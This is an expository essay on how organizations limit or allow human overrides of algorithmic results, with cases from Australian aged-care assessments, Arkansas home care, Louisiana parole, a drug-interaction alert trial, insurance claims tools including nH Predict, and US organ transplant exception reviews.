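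The department changed the result in 132 (59 percent) of the 224 cases where it either affirmed or altered the decision. Critics can cite that rate, while the government can point out that 132 changes are about 0.05 percent of the quarter of a million assessments that assessors carried out in the first half of 2026. Rae made a similar point at the press conference when he said that people had sought reviews of less than half a percent of those assessments.

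Neither percentage is an error rate. Most people who ask for a review believe their level is too low, so 59 percent would be far too high an estimate for everyone. The 0.05 percent figure would be correct only if every person with a wrong result noticed it, asked for a review and got a decision. If 2 percent of 250,000 results are wrong and one in 20 affected people asks for a review, the department receives 250 justified requests. It receives the same number if 0.2 percent are wrong and half of those affected ask. A frail person who lives alone may be among the least likely to ask, and people whose level is too high have no reason to.

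The jump from 170 requests to 989 is also hard to interpret. It could mean that results got worse, but requests for review would also rise if assessors could no longer override results to settle some disagreements during the assessment. A new program with new levels and heavy news coverage would produce more requests too. The increase shows that many more people were unhappy enough to write to the department, which is a good reason to measure the error rate properly.

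The department could pick 500 recent cases at random and have experienced clinicians assess each person again without seeing the algorithm's result. If the clinicians found 5 percent of the levels clearly wrong, the true figure would probably be between about 3 and 7 percent. Having two clinicians assess each person separately would also show how much clinicians' judgments vary, which is the main uncertainty in the government's argument for consistency.

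### The dispute over restoring the override

The tool met opposition in 2026. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and accessible reviews. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties asked the government in an open letter to restore human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a Senate bill to restore the override. The Senate passed it, but the government has blocked it in the House of Representatives, according to *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*.

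The government preferred smaller changes. Assessors can now edit assessments, and an older procedure gives delegates 42 days to request the correction of an error. Both help if someone recorded an answer wrongly, but they don't help the woman whose husband's health is failing, because all her answers are correct.

In a report published on October 26, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the aged-care system unreasonably and that current law does not let assessors replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations that followed Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients. One was to let people seek a review, explain decisions to them in plain language,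 and publish the rules and algorithms behind those decisions. The other was to assign a body to monitor and audit such systems.

The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. They were describing different obstacles. An expert can easily check regression equations if she has them, but the Rules left them out. The department published information about the algorithm on October 6, 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce people's results.

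The Ombudsman's main recommendation is that Parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. This recommendation does not depend on a high error rate, since the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

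That process needs new legislation. Rae said in August that it would give "someone, such as the system governor" (the head of the department) the power to act in a small number of extenuating cases, with clinical input. The government expects the process to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. Assessors could then escalate a case for an exception to the limit, but they still could not grant one themselves.

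The wording of the test will matter a great deal. A woman who gets level 3 when she should have level 4 has received a clinically inappropriate result, but her circumstances may not be exceptional. If the route accepts only exceptional cases, it could work as intended and still leave most ordinary errors uncorrected.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas had already tried something similar in its Department of Human Services, which pays for attendants who help elderly and disabled people at home. Until the end of 2015, nurses visited each person and used their own judgment to set the weekly hours. After that, the nurses only entered answers, and an algorithm sorted people into groups with fixed hours. The state defended the change as more objective than letting individual nurses set the hours.

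*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018), an investigation for The Verge, describes how Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her hours of care cut from 56 to 32 a week although her condition had not improved. It later emerged that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. The software also did not properly account for diabetes.

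Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from applying the new method to them. In 2018 a trial judge struck the method down because the department had not given the public adequate notice of the change. The courts did not rule that an algorithm may never set someone's hours or that nurses would do it better, so with proper notice the state might have been able to keep a hard limit.

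The case is more informative about how errors come to light. A nurse who knew Dobbs could see that a cut of 24 hours made no sense, but had no power to stop it. If nurses had been able to restore hours and record why, the department might have noticed within weeks that many of the overrides concerned people with cerebral palsy. The nurses may well have used their old discretion inconsistently, as the state argued, but a coding mistake affects everyone with the same condition, not just one nurse's clients.

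### Parole eligibility in Louisiana

Louisiana set a hard limit on its parole board, a body that normally has wide discretion. Under a law that took effect in August 2024, a prisoner must have a low-risk score to be eligible for parole. The board can't override a moderate score because it never hears the case. The state largely abolished parole for crimes committed after that date, so the requirement matters for people already serving sentences for older crimes.

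The score comes from TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), a tool the state originally wanted for planning the help prisoners need before they go home. Webster (2025), reporting for ProPublica and Verite News in *An Algorithm Deemed This Nearly Blind 70-Year-Old Prisoner a "Moderate Risk"*, found that the score relies on facts such as a person's work history and age at first arrest and excludes efforts at rehabilitation in prison. The man in the title, Calvin Alexander, lost his chance of parole because of his score. A board that met him could have considered his age, his eyesight and the courses he had taken.

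The limit restricts only the board's power to grant parole. If the tool wrongly rates a dangerous prisoner as low-risk, the board can still refuse parole, but if it wrongly rates a safe prisoner as moderate-risk, the board cannot grant it. A legislature might want this if it cares far more about crimes by released prisoners than about needless imprisonment. The limit also adds consistency, since the same score has the same effect whoever sits on the board.

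But a moderate score doesn't mean that someone will probably reoffend, as the official figures for RisCanvi in Catalonia showed. Louisiana's figures may be quite different, but a rule that denies parole to everyone above low risk is likely to exclude many people who would not have reoffended. Under the old system, the board paroled some moderate-risk prisoners, and the state could see how they did. Once the board paroles none of them, the state loses the evidence it needs to check whether the cut-off is in the right place.

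### A drug alert that doctors could hardly get past

A hospital experiment tested a hard limit more cleanly by assigning it at random. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom and colleagues (2010) divided 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. When a clinician in one group ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, the computer blocked the order almost completely. The control group did not get this alert.

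| Group | Alerts | Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-hard stop | 194 | 57.2% |
| Control | 148 | 13.5% |

This is a very large effect for an alert. In another trial by the same group, clinicians had to respond to a warning about warfarin and certain painkillers before continuing, but could still place the order. They dropped the order after 25 percent of these warnings, compared with 28 percent in a control group that saw an ordinary alert, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The two trials involved different drugs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that blocking an order is much more effective than making clinicians acknowledge a warning.

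The trial of the near-hard stop ended early, after about six months, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. These delays followed about 2 percent of the 194 alerts. The trial was too small to show how many cases of bleeding the alert prevented, so the four delays don't prove that it did more harm than good. They do show that a rule against a dangerous drug combination can be wrong for a patient for whom an untreated infection or clot is the greater danger.

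The block was not quite total, but the delays still happened. How long an exception takes matters as much as whether one exists. Some older people with too little home care may be able to manage for a few weeks while someone reviews their level of care, but others can't. A patient with a serious infection may need the antibiotic within hours, so a hospital that blocks the order needs someone on duty day and night who can release it immediately.

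## Insurance claims: limits enforced through authority levels and performance targets

Hospital software can block an order, but insurers more often let employees depart from a model's figure. They limit how far an employee may depart from it without approval, or later judge her on how often she did so. Authority limits are common in injury claims after car accidents. The use of performance targets came to light in a dispute over how long an insurer pays for nursing-home care.

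### Reserves and authority

When someone reports an accident, the insurer sets a case reserve, the money it puts aside for the expected cost of that claim. The first figure may come from a model that uses what the insurer knows in the first few days, such as the type of injury. The insurer's adjuster then reads the medical records, talks to the people involved and revises the reserve as she learns more, before negotiating a payment.

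An adjuster needs authority both to set the reserve and to settle the claim. If the insurer doesn't allow payments above the reserve, the adjuster has to raise the reserve before offering more. In that case, a model that limits the reserve also limits the offer.

Suppose an insured driver hits a cyclist. The model sets a reserve of $30,000, and the adjuster may go up to 10 percent above it, to $33,000. She expects the claim to cost $45,000, because the cyclist's surgeon has told her that a second operation is likely, and the model's data don't include it. She can enter $33,000, which leaves the reserve $12,000 short, or write a report and ask her supervisor for $45,000. The cost-of-asking inequality applies here too. She has little personal stake in getting the reserve right, because the shortfall may not show for two years, and by then a colleague may be handling the claim.

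If the insurer applies the 10 percent rule to the current reserve instead of the model's original figure, she can raise the reserve from $30,000 to $33,000, then to $36,300, $39,930, $43,923 and finally $45,000. Each increase is within her authority, so the supervisor never sees the claim.

### What a low reserve does to the offer and the accounts

Suppose the cyclist would accept $42,000 today, but the adjuster can offer only $33,000. He refuses and sues. The insurer spends $8,000 on lawyers and settles for $47,000, so the claim costs $13,000 more than if she had been able to offer $42,000. The insurer could lose much more if a jury awards more than the driver's policy covers, because courts in many US states can make it pay the whole award when it unreasonably refused to settle within the policy limit.

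The cyclist may instead need money and accept $33,000. The payment then matches the insurer's $33,000 reserve, and the model's $30,000 looks like a good estimate. An analyst who tests the model by comparing its estimates with final payments will miss the problem, because the limit helped determine the payment. If the insurer trains its next model on such payments, that model's estimates will also be too low.

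A reserve is a liability in the insurer's accounts, so each dollar missing from it raises this year's reported profit and lowers a later year's. With 500 claims like the cyclist's, the case reserves are $6 million too low. The insurer's actuaries normally add an amount, estimated from past experience, for claims that cost more than expected. Suppose adjusters used to reserve such claims at $37,500 and the final cost was $45,000, or 20 percent more. The new limit holds the reserves at $33,000. If the actuaries still add 20 percent, the total is $39,600 per claim, which leaves the accounts $2.7 million short over 500 claims. The actuaries can correct for this if someone tells them about the limit.

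There seem to be no published figures on how often adjusters exceed a reserve set by a model, how often supervisors refuse permission, or whether the adjusters' figures turn out closer to the final cost. US insurers must publish how their estimates for each past year's claims have changed, in Schedule P of their annual statements. Because these figures are totals, they can show that an insurer reserved too little, but not whether a model, an adjuster or an actuary was responsible. The best public material is about software that values settlements.

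### How Allstate tuned Colossus

Colossus is a program that suggests a range of dollar amounts for an injury claim after an adjuster enters the details of the injury. Claims Journal (2010) reported that Allstate, a large US car insurer, used it to guide settlement offers for car accident injuries.

Romano, a former Allstate claims manager, helped write a report on such systems for a consumer group. The Chicago Tribune's *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts* summarizes the report's account of how an insurer sets the range for each of about 600 injury codes in Colossus. The insurer first holds a "benchmark session", in which adjusters who know a region help value hypothetical claims. Later it may modify the software, for example by removing unusually large or small settlements from the database.

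Removing a few cases can change the range a lot. Suppose the database holds ten settlements for one kind of neck injury, eight of $15,000 and two of $40,000. The average is $20,000, but without the two large settlements it is $15,000. There may be a good reason to drop them, such as a coding mistake. But if they were for more severe neck injuries, every later claimant with a severe one starts from a figure that is too low. This can happen even when the adjuster follows the range exactly and nobody overrides anything.

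There is little public documentation of what approval an Allstate adjuster needed to pay more than the range. The range was a soft limit if she had to get a manager's permission, and it worked as a performance target if she could pay more but had to explain her average at the end of the year. State regulators were evidently concerned that the range might bind adjusters in practice. According to CLM, an association for claims professionals, they wanted to make sure Colossus was a guide and not a "controlling factor" in settlements.

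The regulators examined Allstate for 18 months through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). They obtained data on nearly 2 million injury claims and reviewed more than a million pages of documents. Steve Nachman, a New York regulator, told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that they found irregularities in how Allstate used the program, but no "systemic or institutional underpayment of claims". In October 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, including $1.2 million to New York, and to adopt procedures for transparency and fairness, according to the New York State Insurance Department's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Regulatory Settlement over Bodily Injury Claims Handling* (2010).

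Allstate described the money as a fund for training regulators in claims technology. The company also says, in ProgramBusiness' *Allstate Agrees to Pay $10M to States in Claims Handling Settlement*, that the examination found Colossus makes claims handling more objective and efficient.

The Consumer Federation of America (2014), which had published Romano's report, called the examination flawed and said the agreement required only minor adjustments to the tuning. In a consumer alert, it also accused the NAIC of ignoring evidence that Allstate had deliberately cut payments to turn its claims department into a "profit center".

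Outsiders can't easily resolve this dispute, because the agreement restricts who may see the examination's detailed findings. If the examiners compared payments with the program's own ranges, they would have found adjusters who ignored the range but not a range that was too low everywhere. Jury awards, or settlements for similar injuries at insurers without the software, would have been a better comparison. The examination's records could probably have answered most of the open questions about how adjusters respond to a model's figure.

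### How nH Predict forecasts a nursing-home stay

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays insurers a fixed amount per member, so an insurer keeps more if its members use less care. UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020 and has since renamed it. naviHealth manages care for patients who leave the hospital but aren't ready to go home. Many of them go to a nursing facility for rehabilitation.

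Its forecasting tool, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The company told the trade publication Becker's that the comparison considers the patient's cognition, mobility and ability to manage daily activities (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The tool then estimates how many days the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and where similar patients went afterwards.

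UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's progress and may approve more days of coverage but may not refuse them. If the coordinator can't establish that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, a physician who may end coverage. It reports that about 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays and that 122 medical directors work for the company. Coordinators also schedule each patient's reviews with help from nH Predict, though the company says the schedule is up to their clinical judgment.

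Formally, the coordinator can let a patient stay longer than the forecast without asking anyone but needs a doctor to cut the stay short, which is the reverse of most limits on claims staff.

### The targets of 3 percent and 1 percent

Internal documents obtained by the health news site STAT suggest she had less freedom than this. In 2022 naviHealth told its staff to keep the length of nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the algorithm's projection, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 percent, according to Ars Technica. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One former employee, Lynch, told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

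*Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, calls the 1 percent figure an overall target, which suggests that it applied to many stays combined. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients in a period, and their forecast stays average 17 days, or 850 days in all. Suppose also that the forecasts are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 7 days.

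| Target | Extra days allowed across all 50 patients | Patients who can stay ten days longer if the rest match their forecasts | Chance of meeting the target if every patient stays exactly as long as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3% | 25.5 | 2 | 39% |
| Within 1% | 8.5 | 0 | 14% |

Under the 1 percent target, one patient who needs ten days more than forecast puts a coordinator with 50 patients over the limit unless someone else leaves early. Even if she makes no mistakes and the model has no bias, she misses the target about six times in seven, because 50 patients are too few for the differences between actual and forecast stays to cancel out. If the target counted only stays that ran longer than forecast overall, she would still miss it 43 percent of the time. She would need about 6,500 patients to meet the two-sided target 95 percent of the time without influencing anyone's stay.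 One percent may be a sensible check on the forecasts for a whole company, but a single coordinator can meet it reliably only by moving her patients' stays toward the forecast.

Some ways of shortening stays are good for patients. She can arrange home care or order safety equipment early, so that patients don't spend an extra week in a nursing home waiting for a handrail. After that, she has to find other ways to cut the days still needed to meet her target.

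She can't deny coverage, but she can review a patient more often and refer doubtful cases sooner. Suppose a patient needs 28 days, and each review carries a 5 percent risk that someone wrongly ends the coverage. With reviews on days 17 and 24, the risk of losing coverage too early is about 10 percent. With a review every two days from day 17 to day 27, it rises to about 26 percent, even though a physician makes every denial and is equally careful each time.

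The target resembles Frankel's minimum average score because it limits the total but leaves the coordinator free to decide each case. But Frankel's firm sets the minimum according to how much the manager knows, and a margin of 1 percent leaves the coordinator almost no room to use what she knows. The target also makes one patient's coverage depend on which other patients the coordinator has. If her other patients recovered quickly, she can easily approve ten more days for a man who is still unsteady on his feet, but in a month when the others recovered slowly, the same approval could put her job at risk.

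This limit comes from how managers assess staff, so an auditor who read only the company's coverage policies would not find it. The policies let the coordinator approve any stay that meets Medicare's criteria. Exceeding the forecast requires no permission, so there is no form for it. An override log would not show the limit either, since each departure from the forecast is an ordinary approval.

If coordinators work toward the forecast instead of following their patients' needs, an unusual number of stays should end on or near the predicted day. Running the tool on comparable patients in traditional Medicare, whose coverage doesn't depend on it, would show how much stays normally vary around the forecast.

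### The company's answer

UnitedHealth has consistently said nH Predict doesn't decide coverage. In the KFF Health News article *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson said the predicted stays "are estimates only". The company told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In its 2026 filing, UnitedHealth Group says medical directors apply those criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

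At least one record seems to conflict with that. STAT reporters Ross and Herman wrote that two days before a patient named Walter lost her coverage, a naviHealth medical director cited her predicted stay of 16.6 days while arguing that she no longer qualified. However, her insurer was a different company that had hired naviHealth, and the director may have mentioned the forecast without basing the decision on it. One case also can't establish what usually happened.

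More importantly, the targets could have bound the company's staff even if its answer is entirely true. The filing offers evidence that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. But the reported target was for length of stay, not denials, and it applied to the coordinators. UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators can't deny coverage. They still hold much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because a medical director sees a case only after a coordinator refers it, and the coordinator's notes are part of what the director reads.

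### What the Senate subcommittee found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It mainly concerns prior authorization, the permission a patient needs before care begins. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of such requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing facilities alone was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

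UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its review in those years. When it tested one model in early 2021, reviews became faster and refusals more common. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, refusals rose because of evidence that the first reviewers had missed. That may be right, but the minutes don't rule out that reviewers had become too ready to refuse.

The subcommittee's figures cover requests to enter a facility, while the targets concerned how long patients stayed there, so the figures don't show what effect nH Predict or the targets had. Admission and length of stay are not completely separate, since a naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using nH Predict to choose the best placement for a patient still in the hospital. UnitedHealth says coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorization since May 2023.

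Refusals can also rise without an algorithm. Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the sickest of these patients, rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after the company stressed the hospitals' high cost in training sessions. The subcommittee's staff found no clear evidence of how far Humana used predictive tools to refuse requests. Managers can evidently shift many medical judgments in one direction just by telling reviewers what matters to the company.

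The staff's recommendations come closer to addressing the problem of targets than most laws do. The staff warns that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's output even if the company uses the algorithm only to approve requests, and asks Medicare to require insurers' internal oversight committees to guard against undue influence on reviewers.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

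Gene Lokken's family and another family sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Lokken had broken his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care. The two families want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict.

The complaint is the source of the often-repeated claim that the tool has a 90 percent error rate. According to Potter, a critic of the industry, it alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. As with the Australian reviews, the people who appeal are not typical, so the 18 reversals are very weak evidence about the 9,980 denials that were not appealed.

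In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract dispute is about whether UnitedHealth kept the promise it made in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. Performance targets are hard to challenge on this basis, because if a physician signed every denial, the company can say it kept its promise, however strongly its managers pushed coordinators toward the forecast.

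The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, lets the plaintiffs investigate that pressure. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The magistrate judge called the coordinators' records "directly relevant". She did not require the company to produce the tool's source code or data. The code and data would help outsiders test the forecasts, but the personnel records are better evidence of how free staff were to depart from them. The public may never see the personnel records, because the documents will stay confidential, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

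UnitedHealth then sought to add a new defense, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally don't second-guess prices that a company has filed with its regulator. The defense bears on the plaintiffs' argument, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that they overpaid for their insurance. On September 1 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add the defense and told both sides to propose later deadlines. Under the previous schedule, in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until December 31, 2026 to request class-action status, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027, but both dates may be moved back. The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict took the place of physicians. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool.

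### Whether US rules reach targets

Lawmakers and regulators have mostly responded by specifying who may deny coverage and on what grounds. Under the Medicare Advantage rule that took effect in January 2024, an insurer may apply its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, as the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations explains. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review a medical denial before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the federal Medicare agency, CMS, added in guidance that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict the length of a patient's stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

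This clearly forbids a system that stops paying on day 17 because the forecast was 17 days, but it doesn't clearly forbid a performance target. A coordinator who is worried about meeting her target can schedule a review for day 17, and a physician can then apply Medicare's criteria and find that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care. The denial has a lawful basis, even though the review took place that day because of the target.

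California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) took effect in January 2025. Under the act, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and an insurer's algorithm may not rely solely on data about groups of people. Texas went further in 2025 by forbidding automated systems to make such denials even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires the medical director to use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording could help a doctor under pressure to agree with a forecast, but it doesn't cover the coordinator who decides which cases the doctor sees. These state laws probably can't protect Medicare Advantage members, for the same reason that the judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the Lokken claims.

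Requiring a physician to decide can also have little effect in practice. Potter reports that patients in a separate lawsuit allege Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second.

CMS proposed further rules on insurers' use of AI in late 2024 but did not adopt them the following spring. In January 2026 it began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states. Only a clinician may refuse a request, but the clinicians work for the companies that run the reviews. CMS pays these companies a share of the money they save, so they earn more when requests are refused.

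An older federal rule addresses such incentives directly by barring employer-provided health plans from basing decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a claims reviewer is to support denying benefits. The rule doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage. Even if it did, an insurer could argue that a length-of-stay target rewards good discharge planning rather than denials. A regulator could test that argument by checking what happened to coordinators who missed the target because their patients needed more time.

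## What happens to requests for an exception

Organizations that allow exceptions to a model's result can differ widely in how often they grant them, even when they have written criteria and someone with the power to approve requests. In the United States, a national system approves about four in five first requests to move a patient up the waiting list for a liver. Federal prisons approve about one in eight petitions from prisoners whose risk scores would otherwise stop them from leaving early, and few prisoners petition.

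### Asking for a higher place on the liver list

In the United States, a national list ranks patients waiting for a donated liver, so a doctor can't decide on her own that her patient should get the next one. The ranking depends largely on each patient's MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which comes from blood tests and runs from 6 to 40. A higher score means a greater risk of dying soon without a transplant. Children under 12 have a similar score called PELD.

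The score is a poor measure of urgency for some illnesses. A patient with liver cancer may have a low score because her liver still functions well, even though the tumor could soon grow too large for a transplant to help. The national system began giving such patients extra points in 2002, according to *Racial Disparities in Candidates for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Liver Transplant*.

A hospital can request an exception score to replace a liver transplant candidate's calculated one. Eleven regional boards decided these requests until May 2019, when a single National Liver Review Board took over. *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report* (Foutz, 2022) describes the current steps. If the patient meets the published criteria for her illness and the hospital accepts the standard score, the computer approves the request. Otherwise, the request goes to one of three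 groups of reviewers, which handle adult liver cancer, other adult illnesses, and children. If the reviewers refuse, the hospital can appeal to them again, then to an appeals team, and finally to a national committee. An approved exception lasts 90 days, after which the hospital must request an extension.

Some hospitals file a new initial request instead of appealing. They did this 685 times in the two years from February 2020, and 56 percent of these second attempts succeeded.

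### How exceptions raise the score that others need

Each exception that leads to a transplant makes someone else wait, because the number of livers stays the same. Suppose a region has ten livers, and the ten patients with the highest scores have 40, 38, 36, 34, 33, 31, 30, 30, 29 and 28. Five cancer patients have much lower scores, but the board gives each of them 32. They receive the livers that would have gone to the last five patients, and the lowest score among recipients rises from 28 to 32. The doctor whose patient has a 31 now has a strong reason to look for something the score leaves out and request an exception too. If the board usually agrees, the score needed for a liver rises again, and the next exceptions need more points to have any effect.

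*MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes*, by Massie, Caffo and colleagues, found that by 2008 the share of candidates with a cancer exception had grown to 15.5 percent, and the share with other exceptions had risen from 7.0 percent in 2002 to 13.5 percent. From 2005, patients with exceptions had less than half the odds of dying on the waiting list compared with other patients of equal priority. Their odds of getting a transplant were 65 percent higher if the exception was for cancer and 33 percent higher if it was for another illness. *Exception Scores for Patients on the Liver Waiting List*, by Weaver, Schladt and colleagues, reports that between 2004 and 2015, candidates without exceptions died or became too sick for a transplant four to five times as often as those with exceptions. If the extra points from exceptions had matched the patients' real danger, the two groups would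 have had similar rates of these outcomes at the same score.

*Fair is fair*, an article on how to distribute livers, links exceptions to a steady rise in the median score at transplant. Together, the approvals weakened the limit, as Credit Suisse's waivers for Archegos did. The article also cites a study of nearly 79,000 patients in which the regions where livers were least scarce had the largest shares of patients with exceptions. If competition for livers were the only cause of exceptions, the regions with the most scarcity should have had the largest shares, so local habits probably mattered too. In *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates*, Gish, Wong and colleagues examined 6,533 applications from 2005 to 2008 and found that boards denied appeals much more often in some regions than in others.

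The national system reduced the advantage in two steps. From October 2015, cancer patients had to wait six months for an exception score of 28, and their scores could not rise above 34. Since May 2019, the standard exception for liver cancer has been three points below the median score at transplant in the area, according to *Shrinking Giants*, a review of treatments for large liver tumors. In the example, the median of the original ten scores is 32, so the five cancer patients would get 29. Eight patients would still rank ahead of them, and they would compete with one other patient for the last two livers. The lowest score to receive a liver would be 29 instead of 32. These exceptions also can't raise the median used to set later ones, because they are always below it.

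### What changed under the national board

Foutz compared the last two years of the regional boards with a two-year period under the national one.

| | May 2017 to May 2019 | February 2020 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First requests | 12,491 | 10,083 |
| Approved | 88.2% | 80.9% |
| Refused | 6.3% | 16.1% |
| Average time to a decision, including extensions | 5.7 days | 4.1 days |
| Share of liver transplants that went to patients with an exception | 32.8% | 19.1% |

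The refusal rates understate how much stricter the reviewers became, because they also count requests that the computer approved. Those made up 20 percent of first requests in the earlier period and 32 percent in the later one. Among first requests that reached reviewers, the refusal rate rose from about 8 percent to 24 percent. Counting extensions, reviewers approved 88 percent of requests for adult cancer, 72 percent of those for children and 64 percent of those for other adult illnesses. The figure for cancer has changed little since. UPMC, a hospital system in Pittsburgh, reports that reviewers approved 84 percent of 4,179 nonstandard first requests between July 2022 and July 2024.

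Regional differences in approval rates also seem to have shrunk. Five months after the switch, the network that runs the US waiting lists (OPTN, 2019) found no large differences by hospital location.

These changes can't all be attributed to the board, because a new rule on how far livers may travel took effect in February 2020 and the COVID-19 pandemic covered 23 of the 24 months that followed. Stricter review also explains only part of the drop in transplants with an exception. Those transplants fell by 38 percent, while approved first requests fell by 26 percent. The lower exception scores probably explain much of the rest.

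Dropout rates support that explanation. Before the change, cancer patients with exception scores of 29 to 32 had 22 dropouts per 100 years of waiting, compared with 111 for patients with the same scores but no exception. Afterwards the gap was at least as wide (20 against 121), but cancer patients spent only half as much time at scores of 29 or more as before. They spent more time at scores from 15 to 28, where the two groups had almost equal rates (20.5 and 19.9). That range is wide and exception patients probably cluster near the top of it, so they may still have some advantage.

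Foutz also tracked patients whose requests had failed, which few organizations do. Their dropout rate rose from 10 to 20 per 100 years of waiting. A direct comparison of the two rates gives only about a 1 percent probability of so large a difference by chance, though Foutz treats the increase as statistically insignificant because the margins of error barely overlap. The pandemic may have contributed, or the stricter reviewers may have turned down some patients who really were in danger. In the later period, refused patients dropped out about as often as patients who had no exception, but got transplants at roughly half the rate. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove the refusals were wrong, but it is a good reason to reread a sample of the files.

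Exceptions requested by doctors don't necessarily make the ranking more accurate. *The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions* examined 2,026 children listed for transplant between 2016 and 2021. When two children were compared, the one who died sooner had the higher score 84 percent of the time without exceptions and 76 percent with them. Exceptions can serve purposes other than predicting death, but these were supposed to reflect urgency. The share of children with an exception at transplant fell from 67 to 43 percent after the national board began.

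### Hearts transplanted before the review

The US heart transplant waiting list sorts patients into ranked levels called statuses, and a hospital can request an exception to give a patient a higher status than the criteria allow. The national system revised the levels in October 2018, partly to make exceptions rarer. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that exceptions became more common, reaching about 30 to 40 percent of listings, and that review boards approved more than 95 percent of the requests.

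An adult heart patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital requests it, and a regional board reviews the request later. A newer version of the same study, *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, covers 11,508 candidates up to May 2025. Boards denied a request for 7.9 percent of them. About 26 percent, or some 3,000 people, got a new heart before the board had received the application. Some patients got hearts based on requests that boards later denied.

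Aghion and Tirole's alternative to prior approval can't work here, because nobody can take back a transplanted heart. The study recommends reviewing requests before granting them, as the liver board does. But the liver board takes about four days on average, and some heart patients may not live that long. A heart board would have to answer much faster, or keep immediate approval for the most urgent cases. Still, candidates with exceptions were less likely than others to die while waiting, which suggests that many could have waited for an answer.

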